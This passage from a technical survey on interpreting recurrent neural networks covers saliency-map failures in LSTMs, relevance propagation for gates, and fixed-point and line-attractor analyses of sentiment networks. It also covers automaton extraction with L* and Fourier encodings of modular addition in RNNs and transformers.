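Ismail and colleagues tested saliency maps against a known answer by making artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. They filled the sequences with random noise, then added 1 to a box of features at certain steps for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They measured how well each saliency map overlapped with the data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The measure also includes the noise, so even a good map gets a low score.

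They compared a standard LSTM with a modified version that uses what they call input-cell attention. Each step of the modified version receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, so every early input has a short route to the output.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified accuracy | Modified overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
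| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The middle row is convincing evidence that the map missed early steps the LSTM used. The last 30 steps contained only noise, so the LSTM must have used the earlier signal to be right 98.6% of the time. The first row is much weaker evidence, because 53.4% is close to guessing with two classes. That network may never have learned to use the early steps, in which case a map that shows no importance there is correct.

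Long routes may not be the only cause. In another variant, the classifier averaged the hidden states from all steps, which also gives early inputs a short route to the output. Its accuracy on the early signal rose to 99.9%, but the overlap was still only 0.007.

The problem also appeared in brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. Ismail and colleagues trained models to identify what a person had been doing in the scanner, using recordings of a task followed by a rest period. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained no usable information. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the standard LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs ranked highest in the modified network's map lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM had evidently been using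 information that its own map did not show.

Input-cell attention is mainly a way to train a different network, whose loop has to carry less information, rather than a way to explain an existing LSTM. Applying it only to the last ten steps delayed the fading but did not prevent it.

### The same methods on networks without a loop

Saliency maps can also fail without recurrence. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten methods on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which is a feedforward design that slides learned filters along the sequence. They built 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 features over 50 steps. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem with the 2019 LSTM, whose accuracy was near chance.

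Most combinations of network and method failed to identify the informative inputs reliably. For the LSTM, Ismail and colleagues found no clear difference between masking the inputs a method ranked highest and masking inputs at random. Across the architectures, the methods usually found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature within those steps as important. A convolutional network that treated the whole series as an image gave much cleaner importance maps. Ismail and colleagues attribute the failure to the mixing of time and features, but say the mathematical mechanism remains an open question.

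They also proposed a fix that works with any of the methods. It masks one time step at a time and adds up how much the saliency map changes. Where the change is large, it then masks one feature at a time and multiplies the step's score by each feature's score. On the temporal convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for a signal in a fixed place and from 0.225 to 0.335 for one that moved. The improvement is modest, and one example of 50 steps and 50 features can require up to 2,550 extra saliency maps.

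The benchmark weakens the claim that attribution is easy in feedforward networks, because their saliency maps can also highlight the wrong features. Recurrence adds a bias towards late inputs.

### Dividing credit at a gate

To explain ordinary LSTMs without retraining them, researchers developed methods that don't use slopes. One of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each sum in proportion to the terms. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received terms of 3 and 1, their sources get 1.5 and 0.5. Relevance passes through an S-shaped function unchanged, so the function's flatness doesn't affect it.

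In the memory unit above, every input after the first is zero, so all the relevance travels back to the first input without fading. Ismail and colleagues mention a proof by Ancona and co-workers that a common form of relevance propagation is equivalent to using a modified slope. At the settled state in this example, the ordinary factor per step is 0.03. The modified factor is the output of tanh divided by its input, which is one third, times the weight of 3, which gives exactly 1.

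Relevance propagation needs a separate rule for gates because they multiply, and a product has no terms to compare. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 2, the result is 1, but slope times value assigns 1 to the content and 1 to the gate, for a total of 2. In 2017, Leila Arras, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. They tested the rule on an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment. In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared several explanation methods on simple arithmetic and film reviews, and relevance propagation did best overall.

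The rule can miss words that acted by blocking other content. Suppose the word "supposedly" lowers a gate from 0.9 to 0.1 while the content is 2. The product falls from 1.8 to 0.2, but the rule assigns 0.2 to the content and nothing to "supposedly" for its effect on the gate. A map made with this rule can still show which words supplied the content that survived.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, measures how much a chosen phrase contributes to an LSTM's prediction. It splits every cell and hidden state into a part due to the phrase and a part involving everything else, and carries both parts forward to the prediction. To split the output of an S-shaped function, it averages each term's contribution over the different orders in which the terms could be added. Where a gate multiplies a content value, it splits both and multiplies out the parts. If the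 phrase supplies 0.3 of a gate of 0.5 and all of a content value of 2, the product is 1, and 0.6 of that comes from the phrase alone. The remaining 0.4 depends on the phrase and its surroundings together, and the method counts it with everything else. The phrase's contribution therefore includes its own effect on the gate, which makes the method suited to expressions such as "not good".

Two parts can add up to the right total even if the split between them is arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues make this point about Murdoch and Szlam's earlier LSTM decomposition, which was exact but not unique. Murdoch and Szlam justified their choice by showing that decision rules built from it performed well.

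### From LSTMs to Mamba

Transformers replaced LSTMs in most language work, but gates became a problem again with Mamba, whose state update has coefficients that depend on the input. *MambaLRP* (2024), by Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, adapts relevance propagation to Mamba. They found that the standard rules failed to conserve relevance at an activation function, the state update and a multiplicative gate. Their method treats the input-dependent coefficients as constants for each run, which makes the state update linear, and divides relevance equally between the two sides of the gate. In the earlier example, gate and content would each get 0.5. This equal split conserves the total as well as the LSTM rule does, so conservation alone can't show which rule is right.

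Holding the coefficients constant has the same weakness as the frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs, because it leaves unexplained how the network arrived at those values. (A later section discusses the attention matrix that researchers can derive from the same linear update.)

### A loop with exact contributions

Input-switched affine networks avoid the approximation by having no nonlinearity in the loop. The network of Foerster and colleagues follows the rule

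h(t) = W[x(t)] h(t−1) + b[x(t)]

Each possible character has its own matrix W and its own vector b. If R is the matrix that turns the state into scores for the next character, the contribution of the character at step s to the scores at step t is

R · W[x(t)] · … · W[x(s+1)] · b[x(s)]

The scores are exactly the sum of these contributions, one for each character read, plus terms for the starting state and a constant. After the text "annual reve", for example, the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The contributions from "reve" alone make "r" the most likely next letter, and adding those from "annual" changes the prediction to "n".

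The calculation still multiplies one matrix per step, but here a small product means a small contribution, whereas a gradient can be small even when the input had a large effect. A character's contribution faded quickly over the next ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Predictions improved as Foerster and colleagues included up to ten characters of history, then levelled off, so early characters usually did matter little in this network.

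They also trained a 35-unit version to count how deeply two types of brackets were nested, up to a depth of five, and to report the counts one step late. Rotating the state into suitable coordinates revealed the whole algorithm. The matrix for "[" moves a marker for the square-bracket count up one place and leaves the round-bracket count alone. Another part of the state holds the previous counts for output. The computation uses only 24 of the 35 dimensions. A standard RNN's state can't be rotated this way because the effect of the nonlinearity depends on the coordinates.

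The simplicity can reduce accuracy, depending on the task. On Wikipedia text, with about 1.3 million parameters, the network needed 1.58 bits per character to an LSTM's 1.59, where lower is better. With 80,000 parameters, it was worse, needing 1.92 to the LSTM's 1.85. On a larger benchmark of general text, its best result was 1.36, well behind the LSTM's 1.1. The switching is essential, because a version with a single fixed matrix needed 3.1 bits per character on the Wikipedia text.

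Even exact attribution requires a choice about how to assign credit. The formula assigns the whole product to the early character, including the effects of the matrices that later characters selected. If a later character erases part of the state, the early character's contribution shrinks and the later character gets no credit for the change. The gate rule for LSTMs assigns credit in much the same way. The contributions are still exact, so the loop is no more of an obstacle than it is in the linear one-unit network.

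*NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022) also makes recurrence easier to inspect. It feeds the hidden states from every step into one linear classifier, so that each step has its own readable weights. On Adiac, a 37-class dataset, the best such model reached 74.7% accuracy, against 49.6% for the best standard recurrent network. On film reviews, which had to be padded because their lengths varied, the design did slightly worse than a standard GRU. The weights show which hidden states affected the prediction, but not which inputs did, because each state already mixes all the inputs up to that step.

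*Visualizing Linear RNNs Through Unrolling* unrolls linear recurrent networks so that a visualisation tool for feedforward networks can process them. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* notes that linear recurrence often works surprisingly well in practice, although a fully general network needs nonlinearity. The paper tries to identify which tasks require nonlinearity.

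### Disabling units for a few steps

In a network with nonlinear recurrence, an investigator can intervene in the state instead of tracing the output all the way back. As described earlier, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (ICML 2026) disables units in short windows and approximates each step linearly. These approximations are the Jacobians along the path the state actually took, and they show how strongly the units influenced each other at each point in the run.

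Short windows reduce the fading problem. If an effect is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, 59% of it remains after five steps and almost none after 100. Disabling a unit also reveals dependence that a slope would not show. In the one-unit memory, setting the state to zero for a single step permanently erases the stored sign.

An older technique approximates the network around its fixed points, which requires choosing a fixed point. Linearising along the actual path avoids that choice. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) list the choice of fixed point and the accumulation of errors among the older technique's main difficulties. Their remedy was to train the RNN together with a model that switches between linear rules.

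*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (ICML) tested its method on two synthetic tasks. The first used a ring attractor, a network in which units form a circle and a bump of activity marks a position on it. The method recovered the units responsible whether the bump stood still, travelled or jumped. In the second task, the network had to infer a hidden condition from uncertain observations. The circuits the method selected could be decoded as accurately as the full network, even under noise. The method's selections were also more robust than those based on correlations.

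These tests show which units carried a computation and when, but they don't measure how much each early input contributed. To measure one word's contribution, an investigator would still have to change the word and trace the resulting difference through the units.

The ICML study also applied the method to RNNs with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior data. It found that units representing VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, were involved in processing unexpected images, and that a static analysis missed their effects, which occurred at specific times. Further experiments suggested that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's prediction errors, which signal that an image differs from the network's prediction.

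Recordings from real cells make the VIP result plausible. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* reports that expected images suppress VIP cells and unexpected images strongly excite them. *Experience shapes activity dynamics and stimulus coding of VIP inhibitory cells* reports that their activity also keeps rising when an expected image does not appear.

The finding about timing describes the trained network, and an RNN can perform a task differently from the brain it is supposed to model. In *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task*, many RNN units were active when an image was missing, while the recorded cells showed no significant activity.

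## Describing a recurrent network by its states

An LSTM applies the same function at every step. If we know what that function does to the states the network can reach, we know it for step 10 and step 1,000, and may not have to trace an early word's effect one step at a time.

Researchers have used this fact to explain recurrent networks in two ways. One is to find states that stay the same from one step to the next and study how the network behaves near them. The other is to group the states into a finite number of categories and record how each input moves the network between them. Neither method carries over easily to a feedforward network whose layers have different weights, because layer 4 may alter a vector that layer 3 leaves unchanged.

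### Finding the states where a network settles

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find such states by numerical search. They wrote the method for networks that change continuously. In a network that moves in steps, it means minimising

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

Here F(h, x) is the state that follows h when the input is x, so q is half the squared distance between h and the next state. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point, where the state barely changes. The search starts from many states that the network reaches in normal use and adjusts each one until q is close to zero.

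The one-unit memory from the discussion of LSTMs, h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + x(t)), is a simple example. With zero input, a state of 0.5 moves to 0.905, so q is 0.082. A state of 0.9 moves to 0.991, so q is only 0.004. The network has settled states at 0.995 and −0.995, and a third fixed point at 0. Running the network from 0.2 does not find this third point, because the state climbs to 0.995, but reducing q from the same start leads to 0.

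The next step is to approximate the network near each fixed point by a linear rule, using the Jacobian. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are the factors by which one update stretches or shrinks a small disturbance in particular directions. In the one-unit memory, the only eigenvalue is 0.03 at the two settled states and 3 at 0. Small disturbances therefore grow at 0, making it an unstable point that separates the two stored signs.

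Sussillo and Barak applied this to a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three independent bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 set each bit. Starting from 600 visited states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles that were stable in every direction except one. They tested a saddle's role by gradually increasing the pulse that flips a bit. The state passed closer and closer to the saddle and then switched to the other memory. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had no obvious use.

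Some networks use slow points where a designer would have used exact fixed points. One 100-unit network learned to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires remembering two numbers. It stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The position drifted too slowly to matter over the time the network needed to remember the numbers.

### Counting good and bad words

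In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used the same method on networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four recurrent architectures on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

Plots of the network's individual units over time looked inscrutable, but the state as a whole was simpler, with two or three directions accounting for about 90% of its variation. With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve, known as a line attractor. The state moves quickly to the nearest point on this curve, then stays almost still until an informative word arrives.

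The state's position along the line records how positive or negative the text has been so far. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The output weights point along the line, so the network's final answer depends on the state's position on it.

The simplest version of this is the rule h(t) = h(t−1) + x(t), where x(t) is 1 for "great", −1 for "awful" and 0 for every other word. "Great food, awful service, great view" ends at 1. When the input is neutral, every state is a fixed point, so the total keeps whatever value it has. If h(t−1) is multiplied by 0.9, as in the earlier linear example, zero becomes the only fixed point, and the total gradually decays toward it over neutral words.

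The eigenvalues show how close a trained network comes to perfect memory. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which, if λ is below 1 in size, is the number of tokens after which about 37% of a disturbance remains. A factor of 0.9 gives 9.5 tokens, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two roughly 100. The average review has about 175 words. After that many steps, a word keeps 84% of its effect in a direction with a time constant of 1,000, and 17% where the time constant is 100. The network forgets changes in nearly all other directions long before then.

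This is where the repeated update makes the explanation shorter. Near one fixed point, the Jacobians in the product for an early word are all roughly the same matrix J, so the effect of a word k steps before the end is

Jᵏ · (the word's immediate push on the state)

Along the slowest direction, this equals λ₁ᵏ times the part of the push that the network retains. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that this part was positive for positive words, negative for negative words and close to zero for neutral ones, at fixed points all along the line. The direction in which it persisted also matched that of the line.

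### How much the line explains

The linear rule predicts a single step reasonably well. Using the nearest fixed point each time, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. However, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured this error relative to the length of the whole state vector. One word usually changes only a small part of that vector, so the error could be a large share of the change.

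The errors accumulated over many steps until the predicted path diverged from the real one. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task needs little nonlinearity. The approximation can be used to identify the mechanism, but it can't replace the network.

Word counting also works very well for this task. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores the order, scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 88.53% and beat all four recurrent networks. A network trained on such data gains little accuracy by learning anything more complicated than counting, which probably helps explain why the line appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and data. The plain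 RNN trained on Yelp was a partial exception, since its state also oscillated.

This picture extends to more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks that sort text into N categories store evidence on an attractor with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories.

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported a single "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent network trained to predict the next character of product reviews. Its activity tracked whether the text was positive or negative. This is compatible with sentiment being represented along a line in the state space, because that line may happen to run along the axis of one unit. In general, the line runs diagonally across many units, and then no single unit has a clear meaning.

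A label for a single unit can also become wrong as the network runs. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained networks with 12 recurrent units to watch a moving block and report its size, direction and brightness after a delay. They identified the units that carried each fact, and setting those units to zero damaged the report of that fact most. In some networks, the information moved to other units during the delay. A description of the whole state can still cover such a case if it represents the memory as a path through the state space rather than a fixed point.

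### Words that change the meaning of other words

A fixed point exists only for a constant input, but the words of a review change at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a zero input. They note that the average word vector is almost zero, so linearising around that average gave the same results. Their account therefore treats a review as a constant, neutral input with a series of small perturbations.

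The linear approximation can't explain "not bad", because each word adds its own effect regardless of the other words, so "not" can't reverse "bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suspected an unknown mechanism, because the gated networks outperformed word counting on Yelp by about two percentage points.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that mechanism in the GRU trained on Yelp. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model, so the network did use word order.

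The first experiment used an artificial language in which each ordinary word has a value from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A trained GRU again stored the running total as a position along a line, but these two modifiers pushed the state off the line. There, the network responded differently to the same word, so "good" normally raised the total by 1 but lowered it by 1 after "not". The state stayed off the line for as long as each modifier was supposed to apply, which was one step for "extremely" and four for "not".

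To find the modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed the input Jacobian, which describes how strongly each possible next word would move the state, before and after each of the 10,000 most common words. The words that changed the Jacobian greatly included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "two", which matter in phrases like "zero stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words sent the state. The displacement halved about every two tokens in one direction and every three in the other (average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens).

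They then removed these two directions from the state at every step, which disrupted the effect of modifiers but left the counting of positive and negative words intact, as their explanation predicts. They also found that the network's starting state lies off the line, where it affects the opening words of a review as the word "extremely" would. Removing that displacement reduced test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, while removing a random pair of directions had no effect.

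The strongest evidence comes from rebuilding the mechanism without a neural network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took a bag-of-words model, added 400 modifier words whose influence fades over the following words, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| Bag of words with modifiers, beginnings and ends | 95.63% |
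| GRU | 95.84% |

The additions recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage. A person can read every term of the improved model, so it's a much more complete explanation than the line alone. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models make the same mistakes. A count of the reviews on which they disagree would make the comparison more convincing.

The 2020 analysis still starts from the fixed points, because the line they form defines what counts as a sideways push. But it also linearises the network at the displaced states that modifiers produce, which are not fixed points. Changing input is therefore a serious objection to relying on fixed points alone, but a weaker one to using Jacobians at the states a network visits.

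### A network with one fixed point and several behaviours

In some networks, the fixed points reveal almost nothing about the task. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model switches at random between a few hidden conditions and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the current condition. The two-condition version has a 5% chance of switching at each step, so it stays in one condition for 20 steps on average. It produces the symbol 1 in 99% of steps in one condition, and the symbol 3 equally often in the other.

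The RNN received only random noise as input and had to turn it into sequences with the same statistics. Without noise, its state always settled at a single point, whichever model it had learned to imitate, whereas the three-bit memory had eight stable fixed points, one for each condition. Torre and colleagues say that linearising around the single point offers "limited insight", since the behaviour appears only when there is noise.

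With noise switched on, the state of the two-condition network travelled around a closed loop. It lingered in two slow regions, one for each condition, and crossed quickly between them. Torre and colleagues mapped these regions by starting many short runs from each part of the state space and counting the steps until the most likely symbol changed. This took more than eight steps on average in the slow regions and fewer than two during a crossing. They also computed Jacobians throughout the space and found a "kick-zone" between a slow region and a crossing. In this zone, a few directions were unstable and small disturbances could push the state onwards.

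Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to particular units. Two groups of about 70 neurons accumulate the noise, and two groups of three "kick neurons" start the crossings, one group for each direction. In a slow region, a kick neuron's total input is well below zero, so its ReLU keeps it silent. In the kick-zone, the total is close to zero, and a little noise can switch the neuron on. When they silenced the kick neurons, the state stayed trapped in one region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the other region. Interfering with neurons outside the accumulating groups left the switching intact.

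This is a detailed explanation of a network that fixed points alone could not explain, and it relies on the loop just as much. The map of regions is useful because the same update applies whenever the state returns to them. RNNs that imitated models with more connections between conditions combined several copies of the same loop. These are small networks with three output symbols, though, and it's an open question whether anyone could make such a map for a large language model. (A later section discusses fixed points in looped language models.)

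### Turning states into a finite automaton

For a task with a definite rule, a list of separate states may be a better description than a landscape. A finite automaton is a finite state machine, like the ones MIPS builds from hidden states, in which each state has a label showing whether the string so far is accepted or rejected. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extract a finite automaton from a trained RNN with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

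L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be determined by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of zeros and ones that never contain three zeros in a row. L* first runs the network on the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L* builds an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The string "000" is a counterexample because the network rejects it. L* then uses the endings of this string, "0" and "00", as tests. Two strings belong to the same state if the network gives the same output for both whichever test ending is added.

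| String so far | Accepted? | With 0 added | With 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 00 | Yes | No | No |
| 000 | No | No | No |

All four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states, which record zero, one, two or at least three zeros in a row. The strings "1", "01" and "001" give the same answers as the empty string, so a 1 returns the automaton to its first state. After "000" every continuation fails, and the automaton stays in the last state. (The version of L* that Weiss and colleagues use adds the endings one at a time but reaches the same table.)

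This rule is one of seven standard test languages. For each language, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units and recovered the correct automaton from it in under two seconds. For this rule, the automaton describes the network with four labelled states instead of a hidden state of 200 numbers.

Membership queries treat the network as a black box, so L* could also query a feedforward classifier. The hidden state becomes useful for equivalence queries, since nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton. They then explore this automaton and the L* automaton in parallel. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton, some ending must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Running the network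 on both strings with that ending added shows which automaton is wrong. If it is the L* automaton, Weiss and colleagues return a counterexample to L*; if it is the cruder one, they split the region.

A recurrent network can be described by its states because it treats two strings identically once they produce the same hidden state. A transformer has no single fixed-size vector with this property, because later tokens can attend directly to all earlier ones.

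### Errors behind perfect test scores

The search for counterexamples also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the LSTM accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign.

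Another LSTM was trained to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores, but it accepted "aca11" and "blw11". A GRU trained on simple lists in JSON, a common data format, accepted some lists with no closing bracket.

The test sets probably missed these errors because they came from the same source as the training data. For languages in which valid strings are rare, such as email addresses, Weiss and colleagues made invalid examples by changing up to nine characters of valid ones. Short strings with no @ sign may have been uncommon among these invalid examples. Checking more random strings would not necessarily have helped, since random sampling found no error in the email network in the same 400 seconds.

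Access to the hidden states clearly made the search for counterexamples more effective on a task with nested brackets, where L* extracted automata from the same networks using two search methods. With random sampling, the automata handled brackets nested two deep for a GRU and three deep for an LSTM. With the search based on hidden states, both automata reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. That search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, despite its perfect score on more than 44,000 training strings.

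### Networks without a small automaton

Many networks can't be described by a short list of states. For the email network, the search produced an automaton with 134 states before it ran out of time, and the automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to random. The automaton for the digit network had 118 states. The one for the JSON network had 441, and few people would regard a diagram of that size as an explanation.

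Weiss and colleagues reply that a large automaton reflects the network rather than the method, because L* adds a state only when actual strings require it. An older method that cuts each unit's range into equal intervals doesn't guarantee this, and it often gave more than 60,000 states on their networks. They also found that large automata were typical of networks that had failed to learn the intended rule, which would make a failed extraction a useful warning of that problem.

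A network can have a simple description even when its automaton is large. In the digit task, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended rule after 9.5 seconds, and the network's answers matched it on every training and test string. The automaton then grew to 118 states as L* accounted for the network's errors on unusual strings. Someone who wants to understand the network might learn more from the intended rule and a list of exceptions than from the exact diagram. L* can't trade exactness for simplicity in this way because it is designed to reproduce every answer the network gives.

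Another limit is that no finite automaton can check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for every level. L* produced a series of automata that were correct to increasing depths, and almost every counterexample added one level. A person can guess from the series that the network is counting, although none of the automata contains a counter.

A match also calls for some caution, because the regions and the L* automaton can agree and both be wrong. In 54 trials with randomly generated automata, the method recovered exactly the right language 36 times. Once, it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

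Automata would be much harder to use for natural language. An automaton needs a transition for every word from every state, and the Yelp networks had a vocabulary of 90,000 words, whereas the largest alphabet in these experiments had 38 symbols. An automaton would also have to divide the sentiment line into separate steps, although the sentiment the network stores can vary continuously. Fixed-point analysis is better suited to that kind of continuous memory. Automata are a good fit when a network has learned a definite rule over a few symbols.

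## How small networks with and without loops encode the same information

Fixed points and automata describe how a recurrent network moves from state to state, but not how a single state stores its contents. The same question applies to feedforward networks, since each layer also has to pass on several facts in one vector. Researchers have trained both kinds of network on the same arithmetic task and found nearly the same encoding in each. On a copying task, however, small recurrent networks stored the order of the tokens in a way that researchers can't decode with the most common interpretability methods.

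### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Each hour is 30°, so 5 is 150° and 9 is 270°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A full turn ends where it started, so adding the angles gives the right hour without a separate step to subtract 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer memorised those first and answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking.

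The transformer represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the usual identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 150° and 270°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per unit, so the correct answer scores 1.

On the 12-hour clock, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, which leaves little room for error. When the calculation is repeated at 150° per hour, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives the correct answer 2 points and no other answer more than 1. The two versions have different frequencies, because the first goes round the circle once in 12 hours and the second five times.

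Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies. The weights from its 512 MLP neurons to the answers had only about ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing all frequencies except these five from the answer scores reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the model worse than random guessing.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the MLP produces the required combinations of sines and cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives an end-to-end account for two-layer feedforward networks, in which the neurons in effect vote on the answer.

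### The same frequencies in a recurrent network

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a plain RNN with 256 units on the same task, also with 30% of the pairs. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, then answers from its third hidden state. Six frequencies dominated the input vectors, all three hidden states and the output weights.

Rangamani also split each weight matrix into components and counted how many the network needed for perfect accuracy. The input vectors, the weights from input to state and the output weights each needed 12, two for every frequency. The recurrent matrix needed 32. With only the other components, accuracy fell to chance, which is 0.885%, or one in 113.

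In the output weights, the 12 components formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Rangamani could therefore remove frequencies one at a time.

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it and those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The clock arithmetic helps explain the decline. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a slight error can change the result.

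The two experiments don't show whether the RNN has more redundancy or is more robust than the transformer. Removing any one of the transformer's five frequencies raised its loss significantly, but that loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. It could grow many times over while the correct answer still had the highest score.

Most of the transformer account also applies to the RNN. Both networks turn numbers into angles at a few frequencies and hold the sine and cosine of the summed angle just before the output. These functions fit the RNN's final state with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. Repeated training runs with up to 70% of the pairs produced six to eight frequencies, each again with two components in the input and output weights.

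The match was less neat outside the output weights, where single components mixed several frequencies. The recurrent matrix, which has no counterpart in the transformer, needed the most components, and Rangamani doesn't explain why. The result also doesn't show how the tanh units multiply sines and cosines, although Rangamani calls it a complete description. The 2023 account has much the same gap.

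The architecture may matter less here than the word "recurrent" suggests, because the RNN runs for only three steps and Rangamani could analyse each hidden state as if it were a layer. Feedforward networks also differ from one another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared the input vectors of a transformer and two MLPs after training on modular addition. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in the transformer but only about 75% in the MLPs, based on one training run of each.

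Longer sums would test the loop better. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of the task, in which a network combines a sequence of k elements. It shows that an RNN can combine them one at a time in k steps, while a deep feedforward network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log₂ k layers, like the layered solution for parity. A network with only two layers has to combine everything at once and needs a width of around 2ᵏ, which is over a million for 20 numbers. The RNN and deep network results are constructions, so they show that these solutions exist, not that training finds them.

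### Similar patterns that a probe can't always use

Language models also represent numbers with repeating patterns, but the patterns alone don't show that a model has a usable code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, an LSTM and a Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network with a linear update) on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Each model had about 300 million parameters. In all three, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

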